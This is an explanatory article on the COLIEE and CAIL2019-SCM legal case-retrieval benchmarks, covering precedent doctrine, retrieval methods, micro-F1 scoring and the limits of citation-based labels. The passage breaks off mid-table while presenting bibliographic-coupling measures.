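# Legal case-retrieval and similar-case benchmarks (COLIEE and CAIL2019-SCM): what they measure and how far they reflect legal reasoning

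## What are case-retrieval and similar-case benchmarks?

A legal case-retrieval benchmark is a collection of court judgments with an answer key. Researchers give a computer system one judgment, the query case, and compare the judgments it selects as related with those in the key. In a similar-case benchmark, the system receives only a handful of cases and decides which are most alike. COLIEE, a yearly competition, tests retrieval on Canadian judgments. CAIL2019-SCM, a dataset from a 2019 Chinese competition, tests comparison on private loan disputes.

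Case-retrieval and similar-case benchmarks are simplified versions of ordinary legal work. A lawyer with a new dispute looks for earlier cases that raised the same legal question, reads how the courts answered it, and works out whether those answers help or hurt the client. The judge later does much the same with both sides' cases. They do this because courts try to treat like cases alike. *A Practical Guide to Stare Decisis* (Rowe and Katz, 2020), co-written by a Supreme Court of Canada judge, is about the doctrine that courts stand by what they have decided. It traces the idea of treating like cases alike back to Aristotle and adds that people can plan their affairs, and lawyers can advise them, only if they have reasonable expectations of what a court will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that if a court wronged one litigant,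 fairness gives it no reason to wrong the next. Common-law courts still follow some mistaken decisions, and predictability justifies this better than equality does.

### Precedent in Canada

In a common-law system such as Canada's, lower courts must follow earlier decisions of the courts above them. A court should also follow decisions from its own level unless it has a compelling reason not to. A ruling from another province may be persuasive but is not binding.

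The binding part of a precedent is its ratio decidendi, the legal ground on which the court decided the case. Remarks that the court did not need for its result, called obiter dicta, carry less weight. Judges rarely label the ratio, so readers have to construct it, and they can reasonably differ over how broad it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a case in which a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if made carelessly. The facts alone leave this open, but the court's reasoning usually favours one reading. The level of the court also matters. Rowe and Katz observe that lawyers tend to read a lower court's judgment as settling a matter on its facts, whereas a considered statement by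 the Supreme Court can guide other courts well beyond the case itself.

A later court can also distinguish a precedent, which means showing that a legally important difference keeps it from governing the new case. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she relied on the gift and put the property up as security for a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair to show that the later court may let her keep the property, as long as its narrower ruling would still support the result in the earlier case. Her reliance can reverse the outcome even though the two cases share nearly all their facts and their judgments would probably share most of their vocabulary.

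The Supreme Court of Canada set out the steps for applying precedent in *R. v. Sullivan* (2022). A judge examines earlier decisions, identifies the ratio, asks whether it binds or can be distinguished, and, if it binds, decides whether there are grounds to depart from it. The appeal shows how little of this a search can do. An Ontario trial judge had to rule on whether a section of the Criminal Code was constitutional. Three of the four known decisions of his own court on the point had gone against the section, and he concluded that the conflict left him free to choose. The Supreme Court held that he should have followed *Decaire*, a 1998 decision upholding the section, because *Dunn*, on which the most recent contrary ruling relied, had not dealt with *Decaire* at all. (The Supreme Court, which no trial judgment binds, itself held the section unconstitutional.) A good search engine would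 have returned all of these decisions, but working out which one the judge had to follow required examining what each court had considered.

### Similar cases in China

Chinese courts rely mainly on statutes, and earlier judgments generally do not bind them. But the Supreme People's Court wants courts across the country to decide cases consistently, and on 27 July 2020 it issued guiding opinions on searching for similar cases. Article 1 defines these as cases already in effect that resemble the pending one in "their basic facts, disputed points, issues of law, etc.", as translated in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. The US Library of Congress's *China* (2020) puts an "or" in the list, which would make one shared feature enough. The Chinese text lists the features and adds an "etc.", leaving open how many must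 match and how much each one counts.

Judges do not have to search in every case. The duty arises when someone proposes to send the case to a judges' meeting or to the court's adjudication committee, when the governing principles are unclear or not yet uniform, when a court president or division head orders a search, and in "other relevant" situations. The search follows a fixed order:

1. guiding cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and issues;
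2. the same court's "typical" cases and its own judgments;
3. reference cases and judgments from the high court of the province;
4. judgments of the next court up and of the searching court itself.

A judge who finds a similar case at one level of authority does not have to search the next, and outside the guiding cases the judge should prefer decisions from the past three years. The right case to find therefore depends a good deal on authority and date, even before anyone compares texts.

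The retrieved cases carry different weight. Courts should "refer to" a guiding case unless later law conflicts with it, and if a party relies on one, the court must state in its reasons whether it referred to the case and why. Judges may consider other similar cases. A later post on the Supreme People's Court Monitor argues that the main motive of the Supreme People's Court is administrative consistency within the judiciary rather than a wish to follow precedent.

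The practice expanded in May 2024, when the court issued rules for a new People's Court Case Database. Judges must search the database and should align their rulings with similar cases in it, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024). The Supreme People’s Court Monitor reports that by 23 December 2025 the database held 5,216 reference cases, a new type of edited case that ranks below the guiding cases. China Daily's *Feedback from NPC deputies help top court upgrade case database* (2026) describes a request for AI-powered filtering and search by meaning.

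### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

An invented dispute can illustrate how the benchmarks' tasks differ. In case A, a woman sends her brother-in-law $50,000 by bank transfer. She later sues to get it back, and he says it was a gift. They put nothing in writing.

In a retrieval task, the system receives case A and a collection of perhaps several thousand judgments, called candidate cases. It returns the ones it ranks as relevant, without being given the number of relevant cases.

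In a comparison task, the system receives case A and two others, and must decide which of the two is more similar to A. In case B, a father paid off his son-in-law's debts by bank transfer, the son-in-law claimed the money was a gift, and the court had to decide who must prove what. In case C, a woman lent her brother-in-law 50,000 dollars under a signed contract, and they disagreed over the interest. Case C has the same family tie and sum as A, but B has the same dispute, so a lawyer for either side in A would look to B first. If the court instead had to decide how much interest relatives may charge each other, C would be more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with knives, which are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is what belongs on a table. When a comparison task does not state the legal issue, the people who label the data have to choose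 one themselves.

In a paragraph-finding task, the system receives a conclusion from case A, such as "a bank slip alone does not prove a loan", and the full text of case B, which has already been found. It must pick the paragraph of B that supports the conclusion. This is closer to looking for a ratio decidendi, the ground on which the court decided, although a paragraph can support a conclusion without stating that ground.

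### The two competitions

COLIEE (Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment) began in 2014 with questions from Japanese bar examinations, and the organisers added case law in 2018, as Kim, Lu and colleagues reported in *COLIEE-2018* (2018). The judgments come mostly from the Federal Court of Canada. In Task 1, case retrieval, a system receives a query case with its citations hidden and a set of candidate cases, and returns the candidates it predicts the query case cited. COLIEE calls the correct answers "noticed cases". In Task 2, a system receives a passage of decision from one case and the text of a related earlier case, and returns the paragraph or paragraphs of the earlier case that entail the decision, meaning that the decision follows from them. The competition is still running. Satoh's *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (2026) lists organisers from the University of Alberta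 and four Japanese institutions, and includes both case-law tasks alongside work on Japanese statutes and torts.

CAIL, the Chinese AI and Law Challenge, started in 2018 with the prediction of charges, applicable statutes and sentences from the facts of a case. Similar-case matching was one of three tasks in the 2019 edition. *CAIL2019-SCM* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), written by a team including researchers from Tsinghua University and the Supreme People's Court, describes the dataset. Each item is a triplet of cases, A, B and C, and the system answers whether B or C is more similar to A. Legal professionals supplied the gold labels, the answers counted as correct. The system receives a description of the facts of each case but not the court's reasons, where a reader would look for the ratio.

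### How systems search, and how organisers score them

The oldest method still in wide use is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. One common version is

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_{t,D}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *Q* is the query, *D* is a document, and the sum runs over the words *t* of the query. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, *n<sub>t</sub>* the number that contain the word, *f<sub>t,D</sub>* the number of times it occurs in *D*, |*D*| the length of *D* in words, and *L* the average document length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction increases with each occurrence of the word, but by less each time, and it lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every kind. The constants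 *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* set the strength of these two effects; usual values are 1.2 and 0.75.

Suppose the query is "transfer gift" and the collection has 1,000 sentences that average ten words. "Transfer" occurs in 100 of them and "gift" in 10, so the logarithm is 2.30 for "transfer" and 4.56 for "gift".

- "The bank recorded the transfer as a transfer between accounts" has ten words and contains "transfer" twice. The fraction is 4.4/3.2 = 1.375, and the score is 2.30 × 1.375 = 3.16.
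- "The money was a gift" has five words and contains "gift" once. The fraction is 2.2/1.75 = 1.257, and the score is 4.56 × 1.257 = 5.73.

The second sentence correctly ranks first. Changing it to "The money was not a gift" lowers its score slightly, to 5.45, and only because the extra word makes the sentence longer. "She never expected him to repay it" scores zero, although a court might treat it as good evidence of a gift.

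Dense retrieval is meant to overcome this dependence on lexical overlap, or shared words. A neural network converts each text into a vector, often several hundred numbers long, and is trained to give texts that belong together nearby vectors. The system then ranks candidates by how close their vectors are to the query's, so a sentence about never expecting repayment can match one about gifts. Many of these networks can process only a limited amount of text at once, and judgments are long. Xiao and colleagues describe length as a challenge even for their loan cases, most of which exceed 512 characters. The closeness of two vectors also doesn't show which similarity the network detected, which could be the legal issue, the type of litigant or a stock phrase.

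Many systems first use a fast search with BM25 or vectors to cut the collection to a short list, perhaps a hundred cases, and then use a slower model, the reranker, to reorder the list. A typical reranker reads the query case and one candidate together so that it can compare their details, which would take too much computation to do for the whole collection. It cannot recover a case that the first search missed.

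Retrieval systems are scored on precision, the share of returned cases that are correct, and recall, the share of correct cases that are returned. If a query case has five noticed cases and a system returns ten candidates, four of them noticed, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. COLIEE combines the two into a single score because a system could reach perfect recall by returning every case, but its precision would then be very low. CAIL2019-SCM uses only accuracy, the share of triplets that the system gets right, and random guessing would get about half.

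All of these figures measure agreement with gold labels. When Kim and colleagues introduced the Canadian tasks, they wrote that their measures served to rank the submissions against each other "rather than provide any deep performance measure". Xiao and colleagues claimed more for their benchmark. They argued that because legal workers had defined the similarity, systems would have to draw on legal knowledge and could not rely on matching words. An accuracy figure cannot confirm this, since a system may agree with a lawyer's label for reasons no lawyer would accept. Determining whether agreement reflects legal reasoning requires separate evidence about how the labels were produced and how systems perform when the easy cues are removed.

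## How is the COLIEE case-retrieval task built and scored?

COLIEE's organisers hide the citations in a query case and ask systems to find the cited cases. The judge's citations serve as the gold labels, so the organisers do not need lawyers to decide which cases are relevant. The test set had 400 queries in both 2025 and 2026.

### From a judgment to a query case

vLex Canada, a legal publisher, provided the judgments in 2018. In its call for participants three years later, COLIEE (2021) credited the data to Compass Law and listed vLex Canada as a sponsor.

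The organisers replace the citations in both query and candidate cases with the tag FRAGMENT_SUPPRESSED and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. For instance, the invented sentence "The officer had to give reasons, as this Court held in *Singh*" becomes "The officer had to give reasons, as this Court held in FRAGMENT_SUPPRESSED". Some teams have used the tag's position as a clue.

Each judgment is a numbered text file. The training data include a label file that lists the noticed cases for each query case. The organisers release the test data with only a list of queries, and each team fills in the answers. Under the 2021 rules, a team could submit up to three sets of answers, called runs, and could not change its system after inspecting the test queries. According to the schedule Satoh circulated, teams in 2026 had four weeks between the release of the test data and the deadline. *The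 COLIEE 2025 Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule new to that year's competition that teams must use openly available language models, which excludes GPT-4o and Gemini, so that others can reproduce their results.

The organisers have defined "noticed" in different ways. In 2018 Kim and colleagues called a case noticed if it supports the decision of the query case. In the 2021 call, a case is noticed if the query case references it. The second definition describes the label file more accurately, because the organisers describe no check on whether a cited case supported the decision, and a court may cite a case to distinguish it. A noticed case must also be in the collection that the organisers hand out, so the answer key omits any precedent that the collection lacks, even a Supreme Court decision that the judge relied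 on.

The files are long. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) reports a median of 4,573 tokens (words or pieces of words). *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026), by that year's winning team, gives a typical range of 4,000 to 60,000 words, which can only fit the longer files given that median. The team also found French text mixed in with the English and removed it.

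### The 2018 design

In the first year, every query case had its own list of 200 candidate cases. Kim and colleagues released 285 queries for training and 59 for testing. On average, each query had 9.87 noticed cases among its 200 candidates in the training data and 10.66 in the test data.

The query consisted of a human expert's summary and a section labelled as the facts. It left out the decision because the organisers wanted to know how well a machine could find supporting cases for a dispute that no court had yet decided.

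The other 190 or so candidates were a random sample from the database. Such a sample can include relevant cases that the judge did not cite, which the answer key would wrongly label irrelevant. To prevent this, the organisers used an algorithm from vLex Canada to exclude relevant cases, and two legal experts checked the sampled cases by hand. With 344 queries, there were roughly 65,000 query-case pairs to check, so the experts can hardly have read many of them closely.

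Random candidates made the task easier because most of them have little to do with the query. One sample query concerns a lawsuit over a drug in which each side wanted the court to order the other to give a fuller list of its documents. The noticed cases are likely to share words with it such as "affidavit", "documents" and "production". A random Federal Court judgment may be about a deportation or a fishing licence, and a system can reject it without any information about disclosure law.

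The screening probably widened this gap. Kim and colleagues do not describe vLex Canada's algorithm, but any method that removes relevant cases will tend to remove those that resemble the query. Those cases are hard to rule out because they share the query's subject and vocabulary, even though the judge did not cite them. Without them, a system rarely had to distinguish a useful precedent from one that only looked useful. The organisers' baseline, which compared the words in the query and the candidate, reached a precision of 0.26, about five times that of random guessing.

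### One collection for all queries

The organisers dropped the separate candidate lists for each query in 2021. Since then, systems have had to find each query's noticed cases in one shared collection, which the 2021 call describes as a flat list of files. The best score fell from 0.6774 in 2020 to 0.1917 in 2021.

The call gives no reason for the change, and later summaries say only that the task is now more challenging. The new format is closer to legal research, since lawyers don't start with a list of 200 cases of which about ten are relevant. The organisers also no longer have to assemble and screen a new set of irrelevant cases for each query.

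According to the 2021 call, the collection consists of the query cases and the noticed cases, so a wrong candidate for one query is usually a right answer for another. Kim, Rabelo and colleagues report in *COLIEE 2022 Summary* that the test set had 1,563 files, exactly the sum of its 300 query cases and 1,263 noticed cases. The 2023 test set fit the description less closely. Goebel, Kano and colleagues (2024), in *Overview and Discussion of the Competition on Legal Information, Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023*, count 1,335 test files, 319 queries and 859 noticed cases, so at least 157 files were neither.

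Suppose twenty queries in a test set are appeals by refugee claimants. Each cites a handful of cases about refugee claims, and these are also candidates for the other nineteen queries. Knowing that a query is about refugees is no longer enough, because it leaves perhaps a hundred files, among which the system has to find the four or five that this judge cited. Some of the other files may be just as relevant in law, but no one screens them out any more, so retrieving them counts as an error.

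The later task may be easier in another respect. The 2018 query left out the decision, but according to Ngo and colleagues, the files now contain the background, facts, reasoning and decision. A system can therefore use the judge's analysis of the legal question and often what the judge took from the hidden precedent. Alshehri and colleagues found that the analysis and decision sections were the most informative parts of the documents for their system. A lawyer preparing a new case has no such text to search with, because the judge has not written it yet.

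The collection also includes cases decided after the query case, which the query case could not have cited. At first, a single file could be both a query case and a noticed case, and the sample label file in the 2021 call contains an example. By 2025 the organisers were drawing query cases and noticed cases from separate sets.

### How the dataset has grown

The table's figures up to 2025 come from the organisers, and those for 2025 describe the data after they removed duplicates. The sizes for 2026 come from Alshehri and colleagues. Tokyo Metropolitan University lists the organisers' paper on that year, *An Overview of the COLIEE 2026 Competition* by Kano, Goebel and colleagues, among those accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law.

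| Year | Collection | Queries, training / test | Noticed cases per query, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 200 candidates for each query | 285 / 59 | 9.87 / 10.66 |
| 2021 | 4,415 files in all | 650 / 250 | about 5 / 3.6 |
| 2023 | 4,400 training files, 1,335 test files | 959 / 319 | 4.67 / 2.69 |
| 2025 | 6,835 training files, 1,870 test files | 1,678 / 400 | 4.10 / 4.40 |
| 2026 | 7,708 training files, 1,848 test files | 2,001 / 400 | – / 4.38 (calculated) |

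The organisers seem to reuse old test queries as training data. The 2021 edition had 650 training queries and 250 test queries, which add up to the 900 training queries of 2022. The 2023 edition had 959 training queries and 319 test queries, which add up to the 1,278 training queries that *DALDALL* (2026), a paper on generating artificial training data for legal search, reports for 2024. A system trained for a recent edition has therefore probably seen the answers to several earlier tests. The pattern did not fully hold in 2026, when the training set had 77 fewer queries than the 2025 training and test sets combined.

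The collection is still small by the standards of legal research. CLERC, an American dataset that *DALDALL* also describes, draws on more than 1.84 million federal case documents, about a thousand times as many as the 2026 COLIEE test set contains.

The number of noticed cases in the 2026 test set, 1,750, is calculated from the published recall figures. Each recall figure is the number of noticed cases a system found divided by this total, which is the same for every system. Ngo and colleagues list the recall of the eight best runs to four decimal places. A total of 1,750 fits all eight figures, but 1,749 and 1,751 do not. For example, 736/1,750 is 0.4206 and 659/1,750 is 0.3766.

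The results of Alshehri and colleagues also fit a total of 1,750 noticed cases, or about 4.38 per query. Their system returned five cases for each of the 400 queries, or 2,000 in all. If 589 of these were correct, precision is 0.295, recall is 0.337 and the combined score is 0.3141, as they report.

A candidate picked at random was roughly 18 to 23 times as likely to be correct in the 2018 test as in 2026. In 2018 the chance was 5.3%, or about one in 19. In 2026 it was 0.24%, or about one in 420, if all 1,848 files count as candidates. Those files probably include the 400 query cases, since Alshehri and colleagues had to filter out results in which a query matched its own file. Without the queries, the chance is 0.30%, or about one in 330, which agrees with the 0.3% that Goebel and colleagues give for 2025.

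### Micro-F1

COLIEE ranks the runs by micro-F1. To compute it, the organisers pool the results for all queries, work out precision *P* and recall *R* from the totals, and take the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times\text{correct}}{\text{returned}+\text{noticed}}$$

The winning run of 2026 had a precision of 0.4235 and a recall of 0.4206, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.4235\times0.4206}{0.4235+0.4206}=0.4220$$

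The best system in the competition returned about 1,738 cases, of which about 736 were among the 1,750 noticed cases. These counts are again calculated, and they match its F1 score of 0.4220 (2 × 736 divided by 1,738 + 1,750). The system missed more than half of the cases that the judges had cited (about 1,014), and more than half of the cases it returned were wrong (about 1,002).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system gains little by doing well on only one. One 2025 run had the highest recall of that year, 0.5910, but its precision was only 0.0634 and its F1 was 0.1146. It must have returned about 40 cases per query. In the 2018 test, a system that returned all 200 candidates for every query would have had an F1 of about 0.10. In 2026, a system that returned every file would have scored less than 0.005.

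Micro-F1 pools the counts from all queries before computing a score, whereas a macro-average computes a score for each query and then takes the mean. If one query has ten noticed cases and another has one, a system might return ten cases for the first, eight of them correct, and five for the second, all wrong. The F1 scores for the two queries are 0.8 and 0, so the macro-average is 0.4. Pooling gives 8 correct cases out of 15 returned and 11 noticed, so the micro-F1 is 0.62. Micro-F1 therefore gives more weight to judgments that cite many cases than to those that cite one or two.

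Micro-F1 gives all noticed cases equal weight, so missing a routine citation on legal costs lowers the score as much as missing the precedent that settled the dispute. Retrieving a wrong case lowers the score equally whether the case was nearly on point or about another area of law. The order of the results does not affect the score.

The number of cases a system returns affects its score, because COLIEE does not specify how many to look for. The 2018 winner returned ten for every query, about the average in the training data. Alshehri and colleagues returned five. Even if their system had found all 1,750 noticed cases in 2026, it would also have returned 250 wrong ones, and its score would have been at most 0.93. The winning team trained a separate model to predict the number of noticed cases for each query from details such as the judgment's length and year, along with a vector of its text.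 This improves the score, but predicting how many cases a judge cited does little to identify which ones are relevant.

The 2023 test shows how much a wrong guess about the number of cases to return can lower a system's score. Noticed cases averaged 4.67 per query in the training data but only 2.69 in the test data. The winning system's precision and recall imply that it returned about 4.6 cases per query, close to the training average. At that rate, even a perfect ranking could have scored no more than 0.74.

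The organisers also looked for surface features that made some of the 2023 queries harder than others. They averaged the F1 of all submissions on each query and found that this score had almost no correlation with the length of the file (−0.04) and a weak one with the number of noticed cases (0.22). They explained the weak correlation by suggesting that a query with more correct answers gives a system more chances to find one. When they split the queries into four groups by average score, the correlation with the number of noticed cases was strongest (0.40) in the lowest-scoring group, where a single hit makes the most difference, and they took this as support for their explanation. They did not examine the errors themselves because they considered it infeasible to analyse the whole dataset by hand.

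### The data supplier and the duplicates

In 2022 the organisers, Kim, Rabelo and colleagues, announced that they would bring the average number of noticed cases per query in the training and test data closer together, but the gap widened in 2023. Goebel and colleagues explained in their 2023 overview that this was difficult because the data came from an external partner, "which we do not fully control". They promised better sampling, and in 2025 the two averages were close, at 4.10 and 4.40.

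Duplicates have been a more persistent problem. Some cases appeared in the collection twice, as two files with different numbers. A system that ranks a noticed case highly will normally rank its duplicate just as high, and if the label file lists only one of the two, the other counts as a wrong answer. In 2022 the organisers said that the duplicates came from the original dataset, were rare and had no relevant effect on the results. A year later they removed files with identical contents, but they still lacked a good way to catch pairs that differed only in immaterial details.

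The organisers found more duplicate files while preparing the 2025 results for publication, so they removed them and rescored the submissions. The ranking stayed stable, but F1 rose by 5 to 10 per cent across the teams, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that duplicates made no real difference. Ngo and colleagues give the winner's 2025 score as 0.3353, but the organisers' overview, which uses the cleaned data, gives 0.3604.

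## Is a citation a good label for relevance?

A system loses points on duplicate files because the label file lists only one of two identical copies. It can also lose points when two different judgments would have served the judge equally well. If the judge cited only one, COLIEE counts the other as an error when a system returns it. How fairly COLIEE scores measure a system's ability to find relevant cases depends largely on how often this happens.

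### The case for citation labels

A judge chooses citations while deciding a real dispute, after hearing both sides, and knows that a higher court may review the result. Someone who grades cases for a dataset usually has less information and less at stake. In *LegalPincite*, Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) built a dataset from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. They accept that uncited passages may also be relevant, but regard a citation as evidence that the court thought the passage worth citing as authority.

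Citation labels also take little work to collect, because courts have already written the citations into their judgments and a program can extract them. Expert grading is slow, and Rampisela and colleagues point out that crowdworkers without legal training cannot do it. One American collection for testing case-law search has 2,500 relevance judgements, according to *VerbCL* (2021), while *CLERC* (2024), which covers US federal cases, has 105,000 queries. According to *MExAS* (2026), each query is a 300-word passage around a citation. The citation is removed, and the system has to find the case it referred to.

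Extracting citations automatically leaves gaps. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026), which links paragraphs of British judgments to the paragraphs they cite, leaves out citations to cases missing from its collection and all citations to European courts. A British judgment that relied mainly on the European Court of Human Rights would therefore lack labels for its most important citations.

### Why judges cite cases

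The COLIEE label file does not record why a judge cited a case, as *VerbCL* notes. Suppose a Federal Court judge is reviewing the refusal of a refugee claim and cites four cases:

- a decision of a higher court that binds her;
- a decision with the usual wording on how closely she should examine the refusal;
- a case about a claimant from the same country who faced a similar danger;
- a case that the government relied on, which she distinguishes because that claimant could have moved safely to another city.

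If all four are in the collection, all four are noticed cases and count equally.

*Precedent as Rational Persuasion* (Larson, 2021) measured how common some of these reasons are. Larson and his assistants read 55 American trial-court opinions and 144 lawyers' briefs on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted work, and classified 5,638 uses of earlier cases. Judges and lawyers cited cases to support a legal rule about twice as often as they cited them as examples of how a court had applied the law to particular facts. They cited cases for policy arguments about half as often as for such examples. More than 1,500 of the uses served several purposes.

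Judges relied on rules even more heavily than lawyers did. The middle half of the opinions had 4.7 to 7.8 rule citations and 0.9 to 2.5 example citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.0 to 6.4 and 1.7 to 3.8 in the briefs. Fair use is a single area of American law, and the proportions may differ in Canadian immigration cases. But fair use depends heavily on the facts, so one would not expect judges to neglect factual comparisons there.

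A case cited for a rule may have nothing else in common with the case that cites it. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) hid the citations in briefs to the US Supreme Court and had systems look for the missing cases. One brief, about delivering legal papers to an embassy, cited a bankruptcy case to argue that a court should stop at the plain text of a statute. BM25 returned cases on sovereign immunity, and ColBERT, a neural search model, returned cases on immigration. Both topics are plausible for a passage that mentions embassies, but neither is related to why the lawyer cited the bankruptcy case.

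*ECtHR-PCR* (2024) supports the same conclusion, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. With all three models it tested, searching only the legal reasoning in the candidate cases found the cited cases more reliably than searching only the facts. It also worked better than searching the whole document.

Some citations are close to routine. Canadian judges who review a decision by an official or tribunal normally state the standard of review, meaning how far they should defer to the original decision-maker. For years they cited *Dunsmuir*, a 2008 Supreme Court case, for this. Slaw's *Vavilov Dunsmuir Looking for Signals in the Precedential Game of Thrones* (2020) ranks it as the third most cited case on CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. *Vavilov* replaced the *Dunsmuir* framework in December 2019. A citation to either case shows that the judge was reviewing an administrative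 decision, and roughly when, but it reveals very little about the dispute.

A system can also raise its benchmark score by favouring popular cases, whatever the query is about. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) controls for this popularity in its tests on American and European cases, but still describes its results as measuring "the ability to recover citation behavior, not independently adjudicated relevance".

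Lawyers and judges also cite cases to reject them. One brief in Woo and colleagues' dataset cites *El-Masri v. United States* and argues that it was wrongly decided, yet *El-Masri* is still the correct answer for that passage. This is reasonable if the aim is to find every case a lawyer must deal with, since an adverse precedent can matter more than a favorable one. But a high score then cannot show that a system finds cases that support a conclusion.

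### Why useful cases go uncited

Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, compared 325 opinions of the US federal courts of appeals, most of them from early 2017, with the briefs in the same appeals. The courts cited only 16% of the 23,479 cases in the briefs, and only 38% of those that both sides had cited. Of the 7,552 cases in the opinions, 51% had not appeared in any brief. In one appeal, the court itself added 31 of the 33 cases it cited.

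These proportions seem to be stable. Bennardo and Chew describe a study of 112 cases from 1971–72 in an unnamed state supreme court. Slightly less than half of the authorities in the opinions came from the parties, and the court cited one-sixth of those the lawyers had mentioned. Lawyers pad their briefs, so many of the cases that the courts did not cite were probably weak, but it is hard to believe that most of the cases both sides thought worth discussing were irrelevant.

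About half of the labels in an American appeal would therefore depend on which cases the lawyers raised. If neither side finds a useful case, the judge or a law clerk has to find it, and some will search longer than others. Rampisela and colleagues suggest that judges may cite what a legal search engine ranks first, in which case the gold labels partly reflect that engine's rankings.

A judge also needs only one or two authorities for a settled point and may have dozens to choose from. The judge often cites the older decision that established the rule and leaves out later ones that applied it to similar facts. Judges of the Federal Court, which supplies most of COLIEE's judgments, have particular freedom in choosing what to cite because one judge's decision does not strictly bind the others, as explained in a judgment quoted in Riverview Legal Group's *Stare Decisis*.

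The EU's Court of Justice often cites a recent judgment that repeats a rule rather than an earlier one. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) gives an example from *A.B.*, a case about the appointment of Polish judges. The court wrote that a party cannot have the hearing reopened merely because it disagrees with the Advocate General, who advises the court. For this it cited paragraph 27 of *Achmea*, a case about investment arbitration, which has almost the same sentence. *Achmea* in turn cited paragraph 24 of *Polbud*, a judgment from about four months earlier. On this point *Polbud* would have been just as good an answer for *A.B.*, but an answer key built from the citation includes only *Achmea*.

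### Uncited cases that share a precedent with the query

Participants in COLIEE had complained that some of the cases they retrieved were useful but scored as wrong. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka (2026) tested this on the 2025 results in *法的判例検索における書誌結合を用いた評価指標の提案* ("A proposal for evaluation measures using bibliographic coupling in legal case retrieval"). Yoshioka is one of the competition's organisers.

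Two cases are bibliographically coupled when they cite the same third case. Suppose the query case cites a precedent on the credibility of refugee claimants, and another case, which the query does not cite, relies on the same precedent. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka count such a coupled case as useful because a lawyer who opens it will see the precedent and can look it up. They point out that a Japanese evaluation of web search similarly accepted a page if the right page was one click away. A program can identify coupled cases from citation data, so the method needs no new grading by lawyers.

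They took the 12 runs submitted by the four best teams, covering all 400 queries. COLIEE runs don't rank the cases they return, so they counted each run that returned a case as one vote for that case. For each query, they then made one list of all the cases with at least one vote and another of the five cases with the most votes.

Coupled cases made up a larger share of the top five when the query had more of them in the collection. Randomly chosen sets of the same size had a share close to zero, so the larger number of coupled cases alone doesn't explain the increase.

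Of the noticed cases, 641 had at least one coupled case. For about half of these, at least one of the 12 runs had returned a coupled case, though one run in 12 is a low threshold. For some, the runs had returned several coupled cases. The 400 queries had about 1,760 noticed cases in total. If the 641 were counted query by query, nearly two-thirds of the noticed cases had no coupled case, so coupling can explain only some of the systems' errors.

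The runs returned coupled cases that cited two or more of the query's noticed cases about three times as often as those that cited only one. More than 20% of the cases with two or more shared citations received at least as many votes as every noticed case they cited, so the systems apparently treated them as at least as close to the query as those correct answers.

Sekiguchi and Yoshioka's explanation is that a judge cites an earlier case because it shares important facts with the present one, so two cases that rely on the same precedent will probably have similar facts and issues. But judges prioritise the precedent over the most similar case. Because the organisers have hidden the citations, a system that sees two similar candidates cannot tell which is the precedent, and it is natural for it to return the coupled case.

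This explanation of why systems make these errors is persuasive but slightly overstated. A coupled case cites the noticed case, so the noticed case must be older. Judgments often contain dates, and the team that won in 2026 already used each judgment's year in another part of its system. Dates can often show which of two similar cases could be a precedent for the other, although they cannot show whether the judge cited the older case.

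The larger difficulty is that no lawyer was asked whether the coupled cases were useful. The votes show that systems which rely heavily on similar text favour these cases, but that would also happen if the cases merely read alike. Sekiguchi and Yoshioka cite earlier research in which similarity based on shared citations agreed well with experts' judgements. However, *Case law retrieval* (2022), a review of twenty years of work in the field, calls bibliographic coupling an odd basis for ranking, because it compares whole judgments when relevance often lies in a few paragraphs. Two cases that cite the same case only for the standard of review are coupled but may have no issue in common. Larson found that courts cite mainly for rules, which makes this a serious worry, though less so for cases that share several citations.

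### Extended Precision and Coverage

Sekiguchi and Yoshioka propose two measures that give credit for coupled cases. Extended Precision is the share of returned cases that are either noticed cases or cite one. Coverage is the share of noticed cases that a reader can reach from the results, either directly or through a citation in a returned case. If *G* is the set of noticed cases, *R* the set of returned cases and Cite(*d*) the set of cases that *d* cites, then

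$$\text{Extended Precision}=\frac{|\{d\in R: d\in G \text{ or } \text{Cite}(d)\cap G\neq\emptyset\}|}{|R|}$$

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|\{g\in G: g\in R \text{ or } g\in \text{Cite}(d) \text{ for some } d\in R\}|}{|G|}$$

Suppose a refugee case has three noticed cases: one on credibility, one on whether the claimant's own state could protect him, and one on poor interpreting at the hearing. A system returns four cases.

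| Returned case | Is it a noticed case? | Which noticed case does it cite? |
|---|---|---|
| The credibility precedent | Yes | None |
| Case X | No | The credibility precedent |
| Case Y | No | The state-protection precedent |
| Case Z | No | None |

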